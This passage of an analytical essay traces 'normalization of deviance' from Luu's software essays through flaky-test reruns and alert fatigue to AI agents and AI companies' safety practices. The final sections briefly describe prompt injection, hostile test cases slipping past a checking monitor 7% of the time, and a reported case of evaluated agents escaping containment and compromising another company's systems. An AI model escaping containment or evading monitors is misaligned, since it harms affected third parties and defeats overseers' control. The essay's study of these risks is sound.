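Luu turns to promotions because enforcement depends on someone wanting to enforce. Engineers at many companies complain that managers reward people who ship features or heroically fix emergencies, and overlook those who prevent them. Luu contrasts two large employers that both recognized the problem. At company A, someone at the top ordered managers to reward dull but critical maintenance. That person could not decide every promotion, but read survey data, checked a sample of decisions and sent back comments until managers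 adjusted. Maintenance never counted quite as much as new projects, but people could do it without seriously damaging their careers. At company B, senior managers issued pronouncements and sometimes made a video followed by a compulsory multiple-choice quiz. The engineers concluded that management was out of touch, and promotions still went mostly to those who shipped new things.

The comparison is plausible and identifies what company A did differently, which was to check actual promotion decisions. But it comes from one observer, who calls his impression of A subjective and gives no figures for either company. On the podcast, Luu also described good intentions going wrong in a group that set aside a day each month to "do the right thing". Its managers were enthusiastic, but an engineer told Luu that he laughed whenever the reminder appeared in his calendar. Coraline Ada Ehmke, another host,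 had seen such days succeed where engineers felt their managers listened to them.

Luu also takes up Banja's advice to "pay attention to weak signals". Luu uses the term for a clear objection from a person with little influence, whereas Vaughan used it for doubtful evidence about a machine. A vice president who dislikes something knows how to get it changed, but a new employee does not know whom to ask and has grown used to the problem by the time they find out.

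Luu doubts that anyone can turn this advice into a general method, because weak signals are plentiful and most do not matter. He could not fully follow it himself. When the podcast was recorded, he was mentoring someone who had joined about three weeks earlier. He noted the practices that made the new hire grimace, but the team was too busy to fix them.

### What only an outsider finds deviant

Luu's essay never mentions Vaughan or Challenger, and his cases extend the phrase "normalization of deviance" beyond both meanings it had acquired by then.

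| Case in Luu's essay | Earlier standard inside the company | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, November 2014 | Staged deployment | One breach of a known rule |
| Database fix sent to every machine | Staged deployment | A breach under pressure |
| Team without version control | None that Luu mentions | A practice that shocked a new arrival |
| Startup that neglects security as it grows | None | An unchanged practice with rising stakes |

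The first two resemble Banja's broken rules, although a single breach does not show that breaking the rule had become customary. In the last two, a programmer judged the practice by the standard of another workplace, and the group had not drifted from any standard of its own. This is a third meaning of normalization of deviance, in which a group has always accepted a practice that only outsiders find deviant.

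The third meaning, unlike Vaughan's, allows criticism of a team that never had a decent standard. It also makes the phrase easy to misuse, because an outsider's surprise shows only that two workplaces differ. Luu himself complains that companies copy Google's practices even though Google is unusual and its reasoning often doesn't apply elsewhere. An engineer who leaves Google and is horrified by a startup may likewise be wrong to assume that Google's standards apply there.

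Participants in an open source project once told Luu that its frequently broken build was normal and better than average. He compared it with other projects and found it close to the worst of its kind. Readers responded that everyone breaks the build a few times a week and that he must work with "superstar programmers". His count refuted the belief that such breakage was typical, which an anecdote could not have done. It did not measure how much harm the breakage caused.

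Most of the essay has no such support and relies on what Luu saw at his own jobs and what friends told him about theirs. He understandably withholds nearly all the companies' names, so nobody can check the stories or learn what the people in them were thinking. He also does not compare companies that had serious failures with companies that did not. On the podcast he said he had never heard of a workplace without some practice that outsiders would find very strange. He therefore faces the same difficulty that Allspaw did over Knight Capital.

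### Do companies learn only from outages?

*Reading postmortems*, a companion piece by Luu, makes a claim that is easier to examine. Drawing on outage reviews he read at Google and Microsoft, Luu observes that companies almost never send a risky code change to all their machines at once, except in an extreme emergency, but most do not test and stage configuration changes as carefully. It seems to him that "every company has to learn the hard way" that a harmless-looking configuration change can take down everything. When he searched the web for "global outage postmortem", configuration changes had caused about half of the outages he found.

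Luu reasons that a realistic environment for testing configuration is hard to build and that most untested changes do no harm, so working without such an environment is like driving without a seatbelt. His explanation recalls Vaughan's engineers. He also warns that public postmortems are not a representative sample and that he has done no formal analysis.

The search result supports the conclusion that configuration changes cause many of the worst outages people write about. It doesn't justify the word "every", because a company that avoided a global outage by staging its configuration changes from the beginning would have no postmortem for Luu to find.

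He uses the Azure outage as an example of learning the hard way, but it fits badly because Microsoft already had a written standard process for staging such changes, and the engineer departed from it. Luu's *normalization of deviance* uses the same outage as an example of someone skipping a rule, which describes it better. The outage may still have taught Microsoft to make the rule harder to skip, since Luu reports that the big cloud companies all added safeguards after such failures.

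Releasing a change everywhere at once can also be a deliberate trade-off. The engineer with the database fix had a reason to hurry, because a slow rollout would have prolonged the damage the fix was meant to stop. A company that regularly faces such emergencies might reasonably build a fast channel for them. Evidence that staff had noticed earlier trouble and learned to discount it, or had begun using the channel for changes that were not urgent, would show that its use had become normalized.

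The technical cause of an outage is not enough to show whether normalization of deviance contributed to it. One example is the outage at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, quotes the company's report that a "feature file" had doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed. The post classifies this as saturation, the resilience researchers' term for a system reaching one of its limits. The file could have exceeded the limit because engineers had normalized the risk, because they had deliberately chosen speed over safety, or because they did not foresee the problem. Calling it normalization would require evidence that engineers had seen earlier warnings about such files and accepted them.

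### Security, podcasts and testing

Luu's essay soon reached people in neighbouring fields. On 11 January 2016 Schneier applied the concept to IT security and mentioned Luu. He started from an article by the pilot Ron Rapp about a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its crew had ignored checklists. Schneier listed all seven of Banja's factors and wrote that he saw them repeatedly in large organizations. He added two hazards of security work: false alarms that make teams less diligent, and reliance on single experts. He thought the concept especially important in responding to attacks, where people cannot be removed from the process, and called Banja's remedies "good, but general".

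A commenter, AlanS, objected that neither Rapp nor Schneier was describing what Vaughan had found. Schneier wrote of "flagrant violations of procedure" by people who know better, but the engineers Vaughan studied saw nothing flagrant. AlanS argued that advice to confront deviance when you see it would not have helped them, because their actions looked deviant only in hindsight. He was right about Vaughan, though the advice can still work where a security team is breaking a written rule. Another reader, JdL, noticed that Banja lists stupid rules as the first cause, but none of the listed remedies deals with them. He proposed keeping only the essential rules so that people would respect them.

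The Ruby Rogues hosts came closer to Vaughan's original meaning, apparently without intending to. Luu told them about a script he ran regularly that produced 71 warnings. He glanced at the total and investigated only if it rose to 72. NASA's reviewers had likewise compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted. Ehmke's team had gone further and officially classed some failures as "expected errors", which its software now recorded without raising an alert. She said this made her feel "a little dirty". The decision could have been sound if the team had established that those errors were harmless, but it is unclear from the conversation whether it had.

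Later writers mostly passed on the medical version of the concept. CIO's *DevOps and deviance* applies the seven healthcare factors to IT departments, using examples such as filtered alerts and skipped tests. In *Normalization of deviance in software*, Unangst (2017) recommended Luu's essay and also linked to Banja's paper, the piece on postmortems and Cook's treatise, but not to anything by Vaughan.

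DevelopSense's *On the Normalization of Deviance*, which Bolton wrote in February 2023, quotes Vaughan on the launch decision, along with Feynman's warning that earlier successful flights did not prove safety. Bolton describes how the names of account holders vanished from his LinkedIn notifications and returned a few minutes later. A correspondent admired the site's "fault tolerance and recovery", but Bolton thought a tester should take the episode as a sign of a deeper problem. He later found similar gaps in notifications from another day.

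Like Vaughan, Bolton is concerned with an anomaly in a machine, and he advises investigating faults that seem to go away. A reader replied with an example. A tester on an emergency radio project heard a faint ticking in a prototype that had passed every scripted test. The reader could not hear it, but an oscilloscope confirmed the signal, and the team discovered that the radio's signal processor was periodically losing synchronization with its control software. They fixed the problem before release. Testers remember the investigations that find a fault, but neither Bolton nor his reader estimates how many find nothing. A team would need to know that before deciding how many to pursue.

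## Flaky tests, ignored alerts and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

Bolton's advice to investigate faults that go away is hard to follow on a project where tests fail at random every day. Programmers on such projects often set failed tests to rerun automatically instead. In his 2015 essay, Luu mentions @flaky, a Python library that he says people use to report a pass if any rerun passes.

### What a rerun hides

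According to its page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, @flaky is meant for tests that depend on components that are not fully reliable. Instead of deleting or skipping such a test, a programmer can write "@flaky" above it, and the library will rerun the test if it fails. It does this once by default, but the programmer can change the maximum number of runs and the number of passes required.

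Suppose a team runs a test up to three times and accepts it if any run passes. The team then sees a failure only if all three runs fail. If the runs are independent, a test that fails 5% of the time for harmless reasons will show a failure in only 0.0125% of cases (0.05³), so false alarms almost vanish. But a real bug that makes its test fail half the time will show in only 12.5% of cases.

| Rule | Harmless test that fails 5% of runs | Real bug that fails 50% of runs |
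|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% show a failure | 50% show a failure |
| Up to three runs, one pass required | 0.0125% | 12.5% |
| Up to three runs, two passes required | 0.725% | 50% |

Requiring two passes removes most of the false alarms and hides this bug no more often than a single run does. A bug that breaks its test every time shows up under all three rules. In practice, failures often cluster. If a server that the test needs is down for ten minutes, all three runs may fail, and the reruns will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

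A team can use the library and still care about flaky tests. The mark is visible to anyone who reads the code, and the library prints a report on flaky tests after each session. Its current PyPI page also describes a filter that lets a team rerun some kinds of failure and count others, such as a crash, immediately. But the page also lists one option that turns the report off and another that treats every test as flaky. If a team switches on both, any test that fails can be rerun, and the team gets no report of which tests needed it.

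### Chromium and OpenStack

Data in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) show how much a team could lose by discounting tests with a history of flakiness. The study covered 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, from March to December 2022. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times. It labels the test flaky and does not block the build if any rerun passes, and reports a fault if every rerun fails.

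All 10,000 builds contained flaky tests. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault, 897 (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. The system reported faults in 2,415 builds. In 1,766 of these (73.1%), every test that caught a fault had flaked before, so developers who ignored all tests with such a history would have had no warning.

The same data show why people are tempted to ignore failures. Haben and colleagues tested software that predicts which tests are flaky, using 219,823 failures, of which 2,320 came from real faults. When the software called a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also called 1,768 (76.2%) of the 2,320 real ones flaky. Someone who called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time but missed every fault.

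None of this shows that Chromium's developers ignored real faults. The study also leaves out the bugs that reruns are most likely to hide, because the researchers counted a failure as a fault only if all five reruns failed too, and as flakiness if any rerun passed. If a bug made its test fail half the time, the first run and all five reruns would all fail only once in 64 tries.

A maintainer of OpenStack, a set of open-source programs for running cloud data centers, has seen such bugs get through. A contributor whose change fails its tests can type "recheck" to run them again. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 649 OpenStack projects from June 2023 to June 2024 and found 29,911 builds that had failed and then passed on the same code. It estimates that these builds wasted 1,156 days of running time.

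A questionnaire sent to 833 developers and advertised on a mailing list received 15 valid replies. Two respondents often did nothing except recheck and wait. A newcomer who found it hard to get help wrote, "I often just ignore it". The maintainer reported "far too many cases" of intermittent bugs entering the software because people "kept blindly rechecking until they got lucky". Some of those bugs eventually reached users. The arithmetic predicts this, but it is one person's account and includes no count of the cases.

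The maintainer also recalled that OpenStack's tools for tracing intermittent failures fell into disrepair because too few people looked after them. Here a group did move away from its own earlier practice, as Vaughan's concept requires. But the maintainer blamed a shortage of time, and contributors without time to investigate a failure may still think it matters.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that developers also rerun builds in most of the GitHub projects it covers, and that a rerun often does not reveal flaky behaviour. A second failure therefore does not prove that a fault is real.

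*Stuck on Red?* (2026), another study of GitHub, cites earlier research on "snoozed" tests, which kept failing while developers made other changes. Snoozing occurred in only four projects but accounted for 42.9% of the test failures. This suggests that some teams habitually tolerate failures, although a few large projects with many tests could produce the same figure.

### When ignoring an alert is sensible

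On-call engineers face similar odds. If an engineer received 100 alerts a week, only one of them real, and needed 15 minutes to check each, checking them all would take 25 hours. An engineer who dismissed every alert after reading only its title would be right 99 times out of 100. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in one of the company's books on reliability, warns that people who receive too many pages (urgent alerts) start to "second-guess, skim, or even ignore" them, including the real ones.

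Alert fatigue can affect one tired engineer for one night. Ignoring a disk alert becomes a group's rule when an engineer tells the next person on duty to ignore it, or when someone silences it for everyone or raises its threshold until it stops. A new colleague then learns that the alert means nothing without ever having been tired of it. Fatigue can start normalization of deviance this way, but a team can also get used to ignoring an alert that goes off once a month and tires nobody.

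Cutting the number of other alerts would help distinguish alert fatigue from normalization of deviance. Engineers who were merely fatigued should start responding to an alert again, while those who had agreed it was harmless would keep ignoring it.

Google's remedies are meant to keep alerts rare enough that people take each one seriously. *On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. The whole team reviews each proposed alert, and a new one may only email its author for about a week before it can page anyone. The chapter recommends a tracking entry for every page and warns against dismissing a page as "transient", because the fault may return on someone else's shift. It also suggests tracking the average number of pages over 21 days, which can reveal slow growth that is hard to see in a single shift, a kind of cumulative change that nobody at NASA was responsible for judging.

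GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, gives more specific instructions in *An impatient SRE's guide to deleting alerts*. An SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps services running.

| What the engineer finds | What GitLab recommends |
|---|---|
| A known problem | Silence the alert and link to the ticket for the fix |
| A slow problem, such as a disk filling up | Create a ticket automatically instead of paging someone |
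| Nothing that affects users | Delete the alert |
| An alert that is too sensitive | Adjust the threshold |
| An urgent problem that affects users | Investigate |

Google and GitLab give different advice about thresholds, but for different kinds of alerts. Google writes that relaxing a threshold is rarely an appropriate response to a page. It is referring to alerts that go off only when users are getting worse service than the company has agreed to provide, so relaxing one means accepting worse service. GitLab is referring to cases such as a little-used service where one user's errors can set off the alarm. A different threshold there may measure the same standard more accurately.

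Deleting an alert and ignoring it both let an engineer sleep. But when a team deletes an alert, it knows that it no longer monitors that condition, and anyone who disagrees can look up the reason if the team recorded one. An ignored alert stays on the team's list of monitored conditions, so a manager or a new colleague may rely on protection that no longer exists.

Keeping a record is not enough by itself, since NASA's managers signed a waiver for every exception they made. Google's engineers did more than keep a record when alerts overwhelmed the team running Bigtable, one of the company's storage systems. The team's target depended on average speed, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. So many alerts arrived that some pages went unanswered and engineers often missed the problems that did affect users. The team switched off its email alerts and temporarily based the target on the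 time within which three quarters of requests finished. It used the time saved to repair the underlying faults.

The Bigtable team relaxed its target, much as organizations move their limits outward in Cook and Rasmussen's account of marginal creep. But the team did so for a stated reason, treated the change as temporary, and combined it with repairs meant to make it unnecessary. Google reports that progress was faster as a result, though it gives no figures. If the team had kept the easier target after the repairs and then relaxed it again, this decision would have been the first step of a drift.

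### AI agents and permission prompts

In December 2025 the phrase reached a wider audience in connection with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files. In an essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies treat the unreliable output of these models as reliable, a mistake that matters especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. Companies let agents take actions with serious consequences, usually without trouble, and then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

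The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted these passages in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and wrote that they addressed his long-standing worry about prompt injection, in which hostile text that a model reads changes what the model does. No famous case had yet caused real economic loss, and he wondered whether anyone would care until one did. Luu had similarly thought that companies usually improve only after public embarrassment.

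Rehberger's inference is sound, and past success is even weaker evidence of safety for agents than it was for the shuttle's O-rings. Nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail, but attackers can wait until agents control enough money or data to be worth attacking. The passages that Willison quotes also assert that companies have relaxed their oversight over time, but they include no example.

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention to a larger decision.

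Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The trend fits Rehberger's account, but it would look the same if the agent had become more reliable and users had noticed.

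Anthropic also ran an experiment on how people respond as permission requests accumulate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

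The decline is consistent with alert fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue from earlier requests can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers had no code of their own at risk and may have been less careful than they would be at work. The experiment also provides little evidence about normalization of deviance, because it followed individuals through one session and did not examine what any group had come to accept.

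Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The second program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The change follows a principle in Google's chapter on monitoring that an alert should not page anyone if it needs only a robotic response.

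An outsider could call the removal of routine human approval a normalization of deviance. Unlike the companies in Rehberger's argument, which relied on an absence of accidents, Anthropic measured the old safeguard against the new one before changing the default. It also published an unflattering result from Apollo Research, an outside firm whose deliberately hostile test cases still got past the checking program 7% of the time after improvements. But Anthropic sells the product and chose which comparisons to publish.

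### A proposed test for AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, applied Vaughan's concept to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They then argue that all four are visible in AI companies:

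1. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. AI companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China.
2. False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each AI system that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
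3. Structural secrecy, which Vaughan described at NASA, may keep the concerns of safety researchers from reaching those who decide on releases. Several researchers have resigned publicly over their companies' priorities.
4. Independent oversight erodes. AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

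The list describes conditions in which normalization could occur, but more evidence is needed to show that it has. Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions end in failure. They also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence from every industry it covered, although the studies it reviewed provide little support.

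In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents it was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. An incident like this is a warning, or an anomaly in Vaughan's sense. It would become evidence of normalization if OpenAI or its competitors treated later escapes as less alarming without a good reason.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their argument, which is that the full evidence for normalization "only ever exists after the failure it predicts". Resignations and revised safety policies fit their theory but also fit a company learning under difficult conditions, and they write that "consistency is not proof". They also concede that people in AI think about such risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

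One proposal for getting evidence before a disaster is to study how AI companies revise their published safety policies, which state what safeguards certain capabilities would require. Researchers could collect all the versions, judge whether each revision made the policy stricter or more permissive, and place the revisions on a timeline with safety findings and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the limits should become stricter or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

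The paper does not carry out this test. Its advantage is that it measures a company against its own earlier promises, whereas Luu borrowed a standard from another workplace. The result could also be evidence against the theory, a possibility that few applications of the phrase to software have allowed.

Timing alone would prove little, however. If competitors release an important model every month, every revision will come within a month of a release. Researchers would have to check whether revisions follow releases more closely than they would by chance, and the people grading the revisions should not know what happened just before each one. A rival's release can also be relevant to safety, because it may show that a capability has arrived sooner than expected. A more permissive policy can be correct if new evidence shows that the old limit was too strict.

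A harder problem is that the test might detect something other than normalization. A company that loosens its policy a week after a competitor's release may know that it is accepting more risk to keep up. Barkett and colleagues distinguish such deliberate calculation from normalization, in which people sincerely come to believe that the risk is acceptable. To separate the two, researchers would also need the reasons companies gave at the time, in internal documents as well as public ones. A revision would fit Vaughan's cycle closely if the company had once treated some behaviour as a danger sign and now cited a run of uneventful releases as grounds for accepting it.
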